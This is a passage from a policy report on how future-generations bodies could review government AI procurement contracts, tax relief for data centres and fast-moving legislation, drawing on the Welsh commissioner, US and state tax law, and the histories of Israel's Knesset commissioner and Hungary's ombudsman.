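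On procurement, the Institute's doubt will be hard to resolve before 2027. Ministers first expected to bring the new duties into force in late 2024 or early 2025 at the earliest, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Welsh Government sets out timetable for commencement of social partnership and procurement laws*, but the duties began on 25 March 2026. The Welsh Government's *SPPP Act Part 3 Implementation Considerations* (2026) says the first annual reports will follow the end of the financial year, after April 2027, and will cover objectives that applied for only part of that year. The reports will come more than six years after Howe published her findings. She told the committee that she was not sure there was yet evidence of change in practice, and suggested a duty to follow up each review after two or three years.

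Howe also said she had sometimes got results by threatening a review, notably on transport. Her account is plausible, because officials want to avoid an investigation, but it is hard for outsiders to check.

### How government purchasing affects frontier AI

In its memorandum on the Bill, the Welsh Government warned against overstating what public buying can achieve. In some sectors, such as food, public bodies make up only a small part of the market. The warning applies strongly to frontier AI because private investment is so large. A Welsh hospital's choice of model will not change how fast companies build data centres. A large national government has more influence, and much of that influence comes from the terms of its contracts.

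A contract can guarantee much less revenue than its headline value. On 16 June 2025 the US Department of Defense announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI for prototype frontier AI systems for national security. According to its contract notice, the department committed just under $2 million at the time of the award, and the rest depended on later decisions. An agreement like this may still help a company raise money, because investors can take it as a sign of future demand.

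Contract terms can affect people who never use the government's version of a model. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a developer has reason to build one that satisfies its largest customers and sell it to everyone. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Contracts also had to make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency ended the contract over the supplier's breach. People disagree about those principles, but the same method would work for others. For example, a government could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not allowed independent safety tests. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic pushed developers in the other direction.

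A supplier that has done classified work has a further advantage in winning the next contract, because it has already passed the security checks, hired cleared staff and connected its systems to secret networks. It also learns what military and intelligence agencies want, which its competitors may not know. Few people outside government can see how the relationship between the supplier and these agencies develops, which matters for future generations if very capable AI gives lasting power to whoever controls it.

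Governments can come to depend on a supplier even when they pay it almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that each agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. Few officials would object to that price, but staff reorganise their work around the product during the year, so switching to another is expensive by the time the agency has to negotiate a normal price.

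The White House budget office had tried to limit this kind of dependence in April 2025. In memorandum M-25-22, it told agencies to seek terms that would let them move their data and models to another supplier. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, where replacing a supplier may be hardest.

### Reviewing one contract from start to finish

Suppose a Welsh NHS body wants to buy a frontier model to summarise patient records and draft letters. The five-year contract would guarantee the supplier £12 million a year, or £60 million in total, however much the body uses the model. The body could extend it for three more years. These figures are invented, but the new Welsh law would apply to such a purchase, from the design of the competition through the negotiation and award to the management of the contract.

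A reviewer could do most at the specification stage, when the buyer writes down what it wants. Useful questions would include:

- Does the work need a frontier model, or would a smaller one do it with less computing power?
- Why five years, when developers replace their models far more often than that?
- What safety tests must bidders have carried out, and who will see the results?
- Where will the model run, and what will supply the electricity?
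- Can the health service take its records and settings to another supplier?

The Welsh Government already uses a Sustainability Risk Assessment tool that alerts its buyers to risks such as deforestation in a product's supply chain. Officials who check for such risks could also ask AI developers how they test their models. Questions about safety and control would be new, though, and most buyers would need expert help to judge the answers.

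At the award stage, the reviewer would compare actual offers. A cheap bid might include a high fee for ending the contract early, or let the supplier change the model without notice. The reviewer could ask how much weight the buyer gave to price, whether the £60 million guarantee was necessary, and whether the supplier must report serious failures. The reviewer could also ask which uses the contract forbids and who can later relax those limits.

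The buyer can easily treat renewal as a formality, because the three-year extension requires no new competition. But the model may have changed several times by then. A reviewer could ask what went wrong during the first five years, how much changing supplier would now cost, and whether enough staff can still do the work without the system. If leaving has become impractical, the health service has no real choice about the extension and will be in a weaker position at the next negotiation.

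### What secrecy would withhold

In an open competition, the specification is normally public because companies need it to bid. The specification stage, where a reviewer can change the most, is therefore also the least confidential.

A buyer has good reason to keep bids confidential while companies are still competing, since a leaked price would help a rival. Suppliers would also want to protect their discounts, security arrangements and unpublished test results. Even in a section 20 review, a supplier might argue that the law of confidence forbids the buyer to show its bid to the Welsh commissioner. A reviewer who saw the bids privately could still publish an opinion on the length of the contract or the exit terms, but readers would have to take some of the evidence on trust.

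Governments may also choose not to ask for technical information. Executive Order 14319 directed officials, where practicable, to avoid requiring suppliers to disclose model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or other sensitive technical data. This protects valuable secrets from theft, but it also means the government may not hold the information an independent reviewer would need, even if the reviewer has a right to see the government's papers.

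Governments would withhold much more about national security contracts. The Pentagon published the value and general purpose of its agreement with OpenAI, but an outside reviewer would probably not learn which missions the systems supported, how they performed in classified tests or what limits on use the two sides had agreed. For some programmes, even the existence of a contract may be secret. The Welsh commissioner has no say over defence, so would not face this problem directly. A reviewer at national level would need security clearance, and even then could tell the public very little about the contracts that may matter most.

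### Why review after signature comes too late

The NHS body in the example can shorten the contract or drop the guarantee by rewriting a document before it signs, but afterwards it needs the supplier's consent or a right to leave. Howe's procurement review took almost a year, including the pause for the pandemic. If a commissioner began a similar review on the day of signature, the NHS body would still owe £48 million in guaranteed payments when the findings were published. Ministers could accept every recommendation but be unable to apply most of them to the contract until it was renewed.

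A late review has some use because a frontier model, unlike a building, changes during a contract. The new Welsh duties extend to contract management, so a reviewer could ask whether the health service tests each new version before staff rely on it. But the health service's power to refuse an unsafe version depends on the contract terms it negotiated at the start.

Review may also need to happen before a Welsh body places its order. Public bodies often buy through a framework agreement, in which one organisation settles general terms with suppliers and others then place orders, known as call-off contracts. The Welsh duties apply to a Welsh body's order even if an organisation outside Wales made the framework. But the main terms may be fixed by then, and a hospital in Cardiff can do little to change terms that officials in London agreed two years earlier. A reviewer who wanted to influence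 them would have to see the framework in draft.

Howe found that procurement staff were already short of time and struggling with complicated guidance. Earlier review would give them another set of questions, and a delay could leave a hospital without a useful tool. The extra work and risk of delay are easier to justify for a few large contracts than for every software subscription.

Welsh law already contains a form of early warning. A public body planning a major construction or outsourcing contract must consider including certain social clauses. If it intends to leave them out, it must notify ministers, but not the commissioner, and give reasons. When the duty came into force, ministers exempted purchases that had reached negotiation and award, by which point they would expect the buyer to have identified a supplier. The duty would apply to a public body building a data centre for £2 million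 or more, but probably not to one buying access to a frontier model.

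## Tax relief for data centres and AI investment

Tax relief can put far more money into AI than a government contract, and outsiders review it less. A contract names a supplier and a price, while tax relief is usually open to every company that qualifies, and its full cost emerges later as lost revenue. Economists call this lost revenue a tax expenditure because it affects a budget in much the same way as spending.

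Institutions for future generations have seldom examined tax. The Welsh commissioners' formal reviews have covered other subjects. The German parliamentary council that checks ministries' sustainability assessments should see draft tax laws, but it judges only the assessment, not any tax relief in the draft. It is unclear whether any such body has reviewed tax relief for data centres.

### The American federal write-offs

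The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025, lets companies deduct the whole cost of equipment from taxable profit in the first year instead of over several years. The rule covers equipment acquired and first used after 19 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025). Servers qualify, but the data centre building probably does not. The Act extends the write-off to buildings used to make or refine physical goods, but companies deduct the cost of most other commercial buildings over 39 years.

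The Act also lets companies once again deduct the cost of research done in the United States immediately, instead of over five years. They must still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years, so the rule favours American laboratories. A separate research credit directly reduces a company's tax bill. Meta claims it for data centre equipment, according to *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, a post from ITEP, a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks. Senators have asked Meta to justify the claim. Gioino (2026) reports in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta’s tax rate to 2%* that the company said the facilities require real experimentation.

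Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, describes the large cloud companies as taking full advantage of the equipment write-off, which Congress did not design for AI. Amazon's current US tax fell from $9 billion in 2024 to $1.2 billion in 2025, while its US profit rose by 44.5%, according to Common Dreams' *Trump-GOP Law Slashes Amazon's Tax Bill by 87%*. Amazon replied that faster deductions change when it pays tax, not how much, as Rzeczpospolita's *Amazon płaci miliardy mniej podatku. Zyski jednocześnie rosną* (2026) reports. That is true of each server, but a company that buys more equipment every year keeps postponing new tax as the old tax falls due, so the government may wait a very long time to catch up.

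### What an immediate write-off is worth

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers, pays tax at 21%, discounts future money at 8% a year and takes its first deduction immediately. Under the ordinary five-year schedule it would take six deductions, because the schedule assumes a purchase halfway through the first year.

| Years from now | Share of cost | Deduction ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
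|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 320.0 | 296.3 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 192.0 | 164.6 |
| 3 | 11.52% | 115.2 | 91.4 |
| 4 | 11.52% | 115.2 | 84.7 |
| 5 | 5.76% | 57.6 | 39.2 |
| Total | 100% | 1,000.0 | 876.2 |

Writing off $1 billion of servers immediately gives the company deductions worth the full $1 billion, about $124 million more in present value than if they were spread over six years. At a 21% tax rate, the company gains about $26 million, or 2.6% of the servers' cost. The relief works like an interest-free loan, because the company saves $210 million of tax in the first year instead of $42 million, then pays back the extra $168 million over the next five years through smaller deductions.

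The result depends on the discount rate. At 12%, the company's gain is about $36 million. A government that can borrow at 4% loses about $14 million, so the relief can be worth more to the company than it costs the public. The example also assumes that tax rates stay the same and that the company has enough profit to use the whole deduction at once. A loss-making AI developer would have to wait to use it, so the relief favours established companies with large profits.

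The comparison with ordinary depreciation overstates what changed in 2025. Under the old rules, companies could already write off 40% of the cost immediately that year, so the new law added about $16 million to the value of this purchase. The 40% share was due to fall to zero by 2027.

The calculation omits the research credit, the building and state taxes. Many state taxes do not follow the federal rule, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*. Borrowing is a larger omission. A company that buys servers with debt can deduct the interest as well as the cost, and Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* warns that this encourages debt and raises financial risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how much of the return on an additional investment goes to tax over the investment's life. For corporate equipment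 bought entirely with debt, the estimate is now minus 21%, which means the tax system subsidises the purchase.

### State sales-tax exemptions

For many data centres, state tax relief is worth more than federal relief. Texas charges qualifying data centres no sales tax on servers, which saves $62.5 million on a $1 billion purchase at the usual rate of 6.25%. The company never has to repay that money, and it saves again each time it replaces the servers. News From The States reports that 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centres.

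State officials have badly underestimated the cost of tax relief for data centres. Virginia's legislators heard in 2008 that their exemption would cost up to $1.54 million a year, and senators now put it at $1.6 billion, according to Mountain Media News' *Senators propose phasing out data center tax credit, House budget keeps it*. Texas expected in 2023 to lose about $130 million in 2025, but two years later it raised the figure to more than $1 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026). Georgia raised its projected loss for fiscal year 2026 by 664% to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed's summary of a report by Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies and wants to end those for data centres.

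The forecasts failed partly because the exemptions are almost automatic. Any project that meets the conditions qualifies, so the cost rises with the number and size of the projects and has no cap. Good Jobs First also found that 14 states, including North Carolina, did not report their losses. North Carolina's commerce department has since estimated that the state's electricity exemption costs about $20 million a year now and could cost $160 million if companies build every potential project (WHQR, *NC budget framework would roll back data centers' tax exemption*, 2026).

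Virginia's figures allow a rough estimate of the tax forgone per new job. In fiscal year 2025, data centre operators reported 1,610 net new jobs and $33.2 billion of exempt purchases. At Virginia's 5.3% rate, the tax on those purchases would have been about $1.8 billion, or $1.1 million per job. The per-job figure makes the exemption look worse than it is, because the jobs may last for years and data centres pay local taxes. The estimate also assumes that companies would have bought the same equipment in Virginia without the exemption.

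### Business rates in England

The UK government will reward English councils by letting them keep all the growth in business rates, the tax on commercial property, in AI Growth Zones for 25 years. Its *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) estimates that each completed site could bring a council £5–10 million a year, or £125–250 million over the 25 years before inflation.

The data centre's owner still pays the tax, so the rule does not give the company tax relief. The government gives up its claim to the money, which it could have shared with other areas. The rule may still affect what gets built, because the councils that receive the revenue also decide many of the planning applications. Councils have good reason to want compensation for hosting large sites, but the revenue also gives them a financial interest in approving those sites.

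### How much companies build, and where

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 Act will raise business investment by only 0.7% to 2.0%. The Act reduced the annual cost of using corporate equipment by about 2.5%. Tax matters less for equipment with a short life, because most of the cost of using it comes from its rapid loss of value. Under the service's middle assumption about how companies respond, equipment investment would rise by about 1.5%.

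Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. A 1.5% increase would add about $11 billion, even if they spent the whole budget on American equipment. Their spending has recently grown by 84% a year, a rate at which it rises 1.5% in about nine days. If companies respond five times as strongly as the service assumes, the write-off brings spending forward by about six weeks. Shortages of chips and turbines would reduce the effect further. The federal write-off therefore probably has little effect on when very capable AI arrives.

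Other evidence points to a larger response. A UK study by Maffini, Xing and Devereux, cited in Michel's *The "Windfall" Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*, found that companies that qualified for faster deductions increased investment by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points more than others. Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found a much stronger response to the American tax cuts of 2017, although the Congressional Research Service suspects that the way their study treated power companies distorted the result. These studies cover ordinary business investment, and AI companies may care less about a small tax saving because they expect such large returns. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026) found that growth in capital spending among listed companies came entirely from the largest firms that were positive about AI. This suggests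 that expectations matter more than tax, though tax may still have an effect.

Some of the relief almost certainly had no effect on investment. Companies were due to claim $16 billion for equipment they had put into use before the Act passed, according to *Corporations to claim $16B from retroactive GOP tax break, federal report says* (2025), from Senator Warren's office. The relief could have influenced those purchases only if the buyers had expected it.

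State exemptions are more likely to affect location. Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that losing them could raise the cost of new projects by more than 7%. A developer choosing between two states with similar land and power may well pick the one that offers an exemption. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said that taxing equipment in Virginia would "effectively halt investment" there (AP, 2026). State senator Scott Surovell believes the industry would flourish without the exemption. Neither claim has been properly tested, because Virginia kept the exemption in June 2026 and added a tax on data centres' electricity (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

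State tax relief may also affect how much computing power data centres have. In North Carolina, industry officials say exemptions encourage operators to replace servers sooner. If so, the relief adds computing power at existing sites, which could matter more to frontier AI than which state a data centre is built in.

The UK measures also lack good evidence of extra growth. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* points out that the measures do not show how much growth would have happened without them. It cites a review that found mixed evidence on whether residents benefited from earlier enterprise zones.

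### The case for relief

The best economic argument for tax relief is that taxes should not penalise investment. A company that must wait years to deduct a cost pays tax too early, and Michel calls immediate deduction the baseline that economists have long recommended. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that supports immediate deduction, estimates that the permanent equipment write-off will make the American economy 0.6% larger in the long run, a gain that people not yet born would share.

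The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) makes a similar argument about state sales tax. States usually exempt business equipment because they will tax the finished product, and taxing both would charge customers twice. On this view Virginia is not losing $1.6 billion, since it should never have collected the money. This is a good argument for a general exemption, but it works less well for Texas. A data centre there qualifies only if it has at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment and 20 well-paid jobs, so a small company that buys ten servers still pays the tax.

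As in Wales, jobs are a weaker reason to offer tax relief. Virginia's legislative auditors found that most of the data centre industry's jobs come from construction. Competition is a better reason, because a state that stops offering relief may lose projects to its neighbours. But if nearly every state offers a similar exemption, no state gains much advantage and they all lose revenue.

The security argument is about where data centres are located. The UK government wants them at home to protect sensitive data and withstand global shocks. In 2026, US Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden proposed denying the equipment write-off to certain AI data centres, and the Tax Foundation objected that this could drive investment overseas. Such a move would matter to future people if the new host country had weaker safety rules. However, the write-off is small, which suggests it would rarely determine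 where companies build.

### Why tax is hard to review

British chancellors traditionally keep tax measures secret until Budget day, partly because a company that knows a write-off is coming may delay its purchases until it begins. Backdating the American write-off to January 2025 removed that reason to wait, but also gave companies relief on purchases they had already made. In American states, the secrecy often concerns individual projects. Robinson reports in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* that Washington's governor wants to stop public agencies from signing confidentiality agreements about data centres.

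Tax bills also move quickly. The Senate Finance Committee published its 549-page text of the One Big Beautiful Bill on 16 June 2025. On 1 July, Congress's tax staff published a costing of the version the Senate had passed. The House adopted that version two days later by 218 votes to 214, according to Brownstein's *The One, Big, Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), and Trump signed it the next day. A reviewer who needed the final costing would have had two days to write an opinion before the House voted.

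In the UK, a House of Lords committee for future generations could publish criticism of a bill granting such tax relief but could not seriously delay it. Under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill that the Speaker certifies as a money bill can become law without the Lords' consent a month after it reaches them. By convention, the Lords also do not amend the annual Finance Bill.

Devolution also limits which tax reliefs the Welsh commissioner can examine. Welsh ministers control business rates in Wales, so the commissioner could examine a discount for data centres. But the UK Treasury controls corporation tax and equipment write-offs, and the 2015 Act does not cover the Treasury.

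Many reliefs also continue without another vote. The old federal write-off was set to expire unless Congress acted, but the new one is permanent. Texas certifies data centres for up to 15 or 20 years. It had certified 138 by July 2026, 59 of them that year, according to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*. One repeal bill would let existing certificates last until they expire, which would keep the state's promises but extend the cost into the 2040s. Another would end them immediately, which could make investors trust the state less.

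In England, ministers plan to create the 25-year business-rate arrangement through secondary legislation, which parliament can normally approve or reject but not amend. Their policy paper sets a review point in 2030 for the electricity discounts in growth zones, but none for business rates.

### Fiscal watchdogs as a model

Official budget experts have already solved some of these problems. In their July costing, staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025) estimated that the equipment write-off would cost $362.7 billion over 2025–34 and the domestic research write-off $141.5 billion. Congress had access to the figures and passed the bill anyway. In the UK, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) sees tax measures in confidence before the Budget and publishes its judgement of the costings on the day, but the chancellor does not need its approval. Confidential access has risks. In November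 2025 the OBR's report appeared online before the chancellor's speech, and the OBR's chair resigned.

American law also requires a regular list of existing tax reliefs. The US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* estimates that fast write-offs for equipment will cost $81.7 billion in 2026, including tax that is only delayed. After allowing for the tax that companies will pay in future, the cost for equipment bought in 2025 is $52.8 billion. The cost is zero under a second official method, which treats fast write-offs as a normal part of the tax system. All three figures cover every industry, and the Treasury does not give a separate figure for AI.

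Published figures can have political effects without binding anyone. In Texas, the state comptroller's office projected that the state's tax exemption for data centres would cost $3.3 billion in 2028–29, compared with an original estimate of $14.6 million for 2014–15. Auditors found that six of the first 20 data centres they checked had not met the conditions. By the evening of 9 November 2026, 23 of the 31 senators and senators-elect had signed a bill to repeal the exemption. Anger about electricity and water probably contributed, but legislators could hardly have argued about the exemption's cost if nobody had measured it.

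In Minnesota, a commission must examine each tax relief and recommend that the state keep, change or repeal it. The Minnesota Legislative Budget Office has published an evaluation of the data centre exemption under this system. The process covers old reliefs as well as new bills, so it avoids the rush before a vote.

### What a review for future people would add

A review on behalf of future people would start with the years a cost estimate leaves out. The congressional costing stops in 2034, when the equipment write-off still costs $15.9 billion a year. A reviewer could ask for a longer projection and for one that assumes the industry grows much faster than expected. Virginia's estimate was wrong by a factor of about a thousand, and a high-growth projection might have persuaded legislators to cap the total or set an earlier end date.

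The reviewer should also check how officials value long-term effects. An 8% discount rate is reasonable for a company buying servers that last five years. If officials used it for public policy, a $1 billion loss or benefit 50 years from now would count for only about $21 million today.

Cost estimates do not usually cover who gains control of AI. Immediate deductions help profitable companies more than new competitors with no profits to tax. That difference may matter more to future people than the few days the relief takes off construction. A reviewer could ask whether a different design, such as a credit that loss-making companies can claim in cash, would spread the benefit more widely. That design might also speed up AI development and cost more.

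Institutions that represent future generations could also review the conditions attached to tax relief. State legislators have mostly rejected full repeal and tried instead to add energy and water requirements, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks at Risk as States Rethink Cost and Impact* (2026). Relief, like a purchasing contract, could also depend on safety tests for any frontier model that a company trains at the site. A state acting alone might lose the project, so such a condition would work better in federal law.

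Finance ministries can add questions to their existing work. The Government of Canada's *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2026) combines cost estimates with a framework for evaluating reliefs and an analysis of how they affect women and men. It could also include a section on future generations. That section would have to acknowledge that some effects, especially on the risk of catastrophe, cannot be reliably quantified, and a minister could easily give a precise revenue figure more weight than a vague warning.

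## Israel's commissioner, who could ask parliament to wait

Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, was the only person to serve as Commissioner for Future Generations in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. During his term, from 2001 to 2006, Knesset committees were legally required to give him reasonable time to study a bill. By comparison, a reviewer of the American tax law of July 2025 would have had two days between the final costing and the House vote.

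### The 2001 law

Yosef Lapid and five other members of the Knesset proposed the office in a private bill. In its explanatory notes, they argued that politicians tend to solve the problems that worry their voters and leave long-term problems to another government. They gave pollution, damage to pension funds, genetic engineering and new technology as examples of what a commissioner might examine. Jones and colleagues compared institutions in six countries and found that these notes came closest to mentioning existential risks, meaning risks that could end civilisation or cause human extinction.

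The Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2016), a paper the commission wrote while it still existed, includes an English translation of the law. The law covers twelve fields: the environment, natural resources, quality of life, health, education, demography, justice, the economy, development, planning and construction, science, and technology. The Knesset's constitution committee could add more.

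The list therefore explicitly included science and technology. It did not name tax or the budget, but both fit under the economy, and Shoham did work on the budget. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 16 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2003) records that he joined finance ministry officials at a May 2003 committee meeting on Israel's constitutional law on taxes and the budget. It is unclear whether he ever reviewed a particular tax relief.

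The commissioner's list of policy areas did not include defence or foreign affairs. A similar gap today could exclude some AI infrastructure, because a government could present a data centre for military use as a defence project.

### An office inside parliament

The commissioner's office was part of parliament and had a separate line in its budget. A panel of three Knesset members and three academics proposed candidates, and the Speaker appointed one of them for five years with the approval of the House Committee, which manages the Knesset's own affairs. The Speaker could reappoint a commissioner but could dismiss one only for misconduct, incapacity or a serious criminal conviction. Shoham had been legal adviser to the constitution committee when it considered Lapid's bill, according to the Knesset's minutes, *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט* (2000).

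Shoham could demand any information he needed from the bodies that Israel's state auditor inspects, including ministries, local authorities and state companies. Unlike the Welsh commissioner, he did not have to open a formal review first. The finance ministry, for example, would have had to show him its estimate of what a tax holiday would cost. A minister could withhold papers if releasing them might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety, but had to hand over any parts that were safe to release. Shoham could not have obtained a private developer's plans unless a public body held a copy.

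### How a right to time became a power to delay

The law set out a route for each bill:

1. Knesset staff sent the commissioner every bill. Committees also sent him draft regulations that needed their approval or advice, unless the law made them confidential.
2. He chose the ones he thought important for future generations and notified the Speaker or the committee.
3. The committee chair had to invite him to the debate and agree its timing with him, allowing "reasonable time" to collect data and prepare an opinion.
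4. A summary of his opinion on a bill went to the full Knesset before the next vote.

This procedure did not let him stop a vote. The law did not define reasonable time in days or set a penalty for a committee that went ahead without him. In the English translation, the time is "at his discretion", where "his" probably refers to the commissioner but could refer to the chair.

The commissioner's power to delay came from the parliamentary timetable. Suppose a minister needed a bill passed before a recess in three weeks, and the commissioner asked for four weeks to obtain and study the papers. The minister could miss the deadline, press on and be accused of breaking parliament's own law, or change the clause that worried the commissioner. The commission's procedure allowed such a bargain. A flow chart in the Knesset paper shows that after a "prior agreement" with the commissioner on changes,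 a bill could go to its final readings without his having to submit an opinion.

The power was weaker than a veto, because the Knesset could hear the commissioner's opinion and still vote the other way. Dov Khenin, a member who supported the office, told the House Committee that it had done so in the past, according to *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010), the minutes of a debate on abolishing the office. The World Future Council, a foundation that promotes such institutions, nevertheless called the power an informal veto, according to NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, and Jones and colleagues write of an "effective veto".

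### What Shoham did with his powers

Shoham wrote that a commissioner who delayed a bill risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes him as saying he rarely used the power, and then only "implicitly and behind the scenes". This makes it very hard to link a delay to a particular bill. Two of the successes he claimed show the kind of influence he had, but it is unclear whether delay played a part in either.

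In October 2006 Shoham told the House Committee that his office had fought hard over 45 billion shekels and made sure that Israel Railways' assets would be used to develop the network (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת*, 2006). He also sat on the steering committee for a new mandatory pension law. Bad forecasts had left Israel's pension funds in deficit, and he later said his office had started the Knesset's move to raise the retirement age. A government facing a pension crisis would have had other reasons to act, so his office may only have hastened the change.

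Over five years the commissioner intervened on 273 matters, including 93 bills, about one bill every three weeks. His office had six posts, including his own. He said he usually proposed changes to a bill and seldom opposed it outright.

His demands on the budget caused more conflict and put him at odds with the leaders of the governing coalition. He wanted the government to budget for several years at a time and to think further ahead in the Arrangements Law, a package of economic measures that it passes alongside the budget. A right to extra time is most valuable on a large package with a fixed deadline, but using it there also antagonizes the most powerful people.

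### How the office ended

Shoham's term ended in 2006 and the Knesset did not appoint a successor. The law called for an appointment at least 30 days before a term ended, but only "if at all possible".

In October that year Avigdor Yitzhaki, the coalition's chairman, asked the House Committee to speed up a bill to abolish the office. Yitzhaki had previously run the prime minister's office, and Shoham told the committee that Yitzhaki would remember the fight over the railways. Yitzhaki said he supported the commission's purpose but had made little use of its work. He wanted to repeal the law before a new commissioner began a five-year term, and quickly replace it with something more efficient.

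He put the cost at 5 million shekels a year, while Shoham said it was 2.3 million. The committee's chair then asked Shoham and his staff to leave so that members could speak freely. Zehava Gal-On, a committee member, objected that lobbyists could stay for debates that affected their clients.

Yitzhaki's bill did not become law, but the post stayed empty. In November 2010 Yariv Levin, by then chair of the House Committee, and Moshe Gafni introduced a new repeal bill. Gafni argued that the Knesset was breaking its own law by leaving the post vacant and should therefore repeal that law. Shoham replied that other countries were copying the idea and that Hungary had created its ombudsman for future generations on Israel's example. The Knesset abolished the post that year.

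The replacement that Yitzhaki had promised never came. Five Knesset members proposed a new commission in a bill, *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021), but it did not pass either.

### Was the commissioner too powerful?

The usual explanation is that Israel's commissioner lost his post after one term because of powers such as the ability to delay laws. The researchers Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor McKillop gave this explanation to an inquiry by the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee when they warned against making commissioners too powerful. A 2013 paper from the Knesset's research centre, quoted by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, gives two reasons for abolishing the office: its cost, and Knesset members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work.

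The 2010 debate casts doubt on how much the power to delay contributed to opposition to the office. Shoham offered to give it up. Environmental groups and the national students' union suggested further limits, including a ban on work in foreign affairs and security and a chance for each new Knesset to replace the commissioner. Levin still refused. He accepted that members needed information about long-term effects, but he objected to an unelected official publicly telling them what was good for future generations, an objection that would have applied equally to an office that could only advise. He said an elected member who disagreed with such a figure would start the argument at a disadvantage.

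By then, the office had been inactive for four years. It had effectively ended in 2006, when no one was appointed to run it, and anger about delays may have mattered more in that decision. Shoham thought that the campaign against him began after a change of government and Speaker, and that it came from people whose interests his long-term proposals had harmed. He was not a neutral witness, but Nitzan Horowitz, who also defended the office, acknowledged that there might have been personal motives.

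Cost alone is a weak explanation. Even Yitzhaki's figure was small for a national institution, and Shoham pointed out that the Knesset could pay his successor less. But members who thought the office duplicated other work would have found any cost hard to justify. The Knesset's research centre had grown considerably by 2010 and had its own right to obtain information, but its role was to answer members' questions. It could not recommend a course of action or, at that time, start work on its own initiative.

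The office also had few active supporters in parliament. When a subcommittee met in February 2004 to hear about Shoham's work, the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 2 לוועדת המשנה (של ועדת הכנסת) לעניין נציב הדורות הבאים* (2004) lists the chair as the only member present. Dozens of civic groups campaigned to save the office in 2010, but it had stopped working years earlier. Some likely allies also backed repeal, including Rachel Adatto, a member active on environmental issues, because the environment ministry and the Knesset's committees had become stronger since 2001.

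All these weaknesses were worse because the office's authority rested on a single commissioner whose term had a known end date. Once it ended, the Speaker could silence the office by leaving the post empty, so opponents did not have to dismiss Shoham or win a vote. Personal dislike of Shoham cannot explain the final repeal, since Gafni called him serious and talented and said he was sorry Shoham had left.

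The office's strength therefore only partly explains its end. Its authority created resentment, but the office probably ended when it did because the commissioner's term expired while few members of parliament were willing to defend it. This matters for Wales, which also relies on one commissioner with a fixed term. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee has recommended that ministers consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner. That might protect the office from ministers, but Israel's parliament already had both powers and let its own commission lapse.

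### What the right would mean for a fast investment bill

Suppose a government introduces a bill that gives data centres a 20-year tax holiday and wants it passed in five weeks. Under the Israeli rules, a commissioner would see the bill at the start and could ask the finance ministry for its revenue forecasts. If the ministry took two weeks to reply and the commissioner needed four more to check the figures, the opinion would arrive a week after the planned final vote. The government would have to wait, ignore a legal duty or offer a change, such as ending the tax holiday after ten years.

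Horowitz made a similar case for the office in 2010. He said railways, roads and ports cost tens of billions of shekels and take decades to build, so parliament needs someone to explain the long-term effects of the laws that govern them. A better decision about a 20-year commitment is worth a few extra weeks. But investors could fairly object to a right to "reasonable time" with no upper limit, and a government could call any request excessive. A fixed number of days would reduce both problems.

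If the commissioner privately bargained for a change to a bill and then did not submit an opinion, the public might never learn what else was wrong with the bill.

The right would also be difficult to use well. An office of six people could not properly analyse a bill like the 549-page American tax text in a few weeks unless it had studied the likely measures in advance. The Israeli right applied only to bills and to regulations that came before a Knesset committee, so a commissioner could not have used it to delay a defence contract, a planning permission or a data centre's place in the grid queue, which officials can usually decide without a vote in parliament.

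## Hungary's ombudsman, who could investigate and go to court

In November 2007, a year after Israel's commissioner left office without a successor, Hungary's parliament created a Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations. Unlike Israel's commissioner, who worked mainly on bills, Hungary's was an ombudsman and could go to court. The office worked in this form for about three years, until a new constitution placed it under a general ombudsman, where it survives with fewer powers.

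### How the office began

An environmental group, Protect the Future, had campaigned for the office for years. In 2001 it drafted a bill with the help of László Sólyom, a constitutional lawyer, but parliament did not pass it. In 2007 all five parliamentary parties agreed on the idea. Sólyom, by then president, nominated the lawyer Sándor Fülöp, and parliament elected him on 26 May 2008 for six years. His office opened that December with 35 staff, compared with six posts in the Israeli office.

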